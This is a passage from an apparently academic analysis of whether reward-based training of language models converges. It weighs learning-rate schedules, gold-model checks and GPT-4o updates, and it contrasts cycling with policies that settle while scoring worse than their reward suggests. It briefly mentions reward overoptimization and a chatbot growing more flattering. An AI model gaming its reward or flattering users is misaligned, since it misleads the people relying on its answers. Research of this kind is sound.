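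Training schedules can also make a policy look more settled than it is. Wolf and colleagues gradually cut the learning rate to a tenth of its initial value, so their policies would have changed more slowly even if the reward was still pushing them in some direction. They also compared rounds by gold score and distance from the original model. Two policies can match on both measures and still give different answers, so the levelling off after round three doesn't show that the loop had reached a stable policy.

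A single higher-scoring policy would refute the second claim, that training has found the best policy for its reward, but failing to find one proves little when the number of possible responses is enormous. Testing the third claim requires a standard independent of the reward, such as a gold model, a known correct answer or a more careful judge. Without such a standard, Wen and colleagues would have seen only that approval had gone up.

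Deployed systems provide even less evidence about convergence. The public sees only the versions a company releases, and Willison (2025) notes that the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT had received five major updates since its launch. Developers change the data and rewards between such updates, so a shift in behaviour could come from those changes rather than a training loop that fails to converge. If a chatbot became more flattering and then less so, that alone would not be evidence of a cycle.

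Across these experiments, the most common failure is of the third claim, in which training levels off but the policy it produces is worse than its reward suggests. Clear evidence of cycling comes from theory and from simulations designed to have cyclic preferences. The choice of experiments partly explains this contrast. A single gold reward model cannot produce cyclic preferences, and a frozen reward cannot respond to the policy, so most of the language model runs excluded these causes of cycling. The runs are therefore good evidence that a policy can settle and still be wrong, but weak evidence that cycling would be rare if people with conflicting or changing preferences supplied new judgements in every round.
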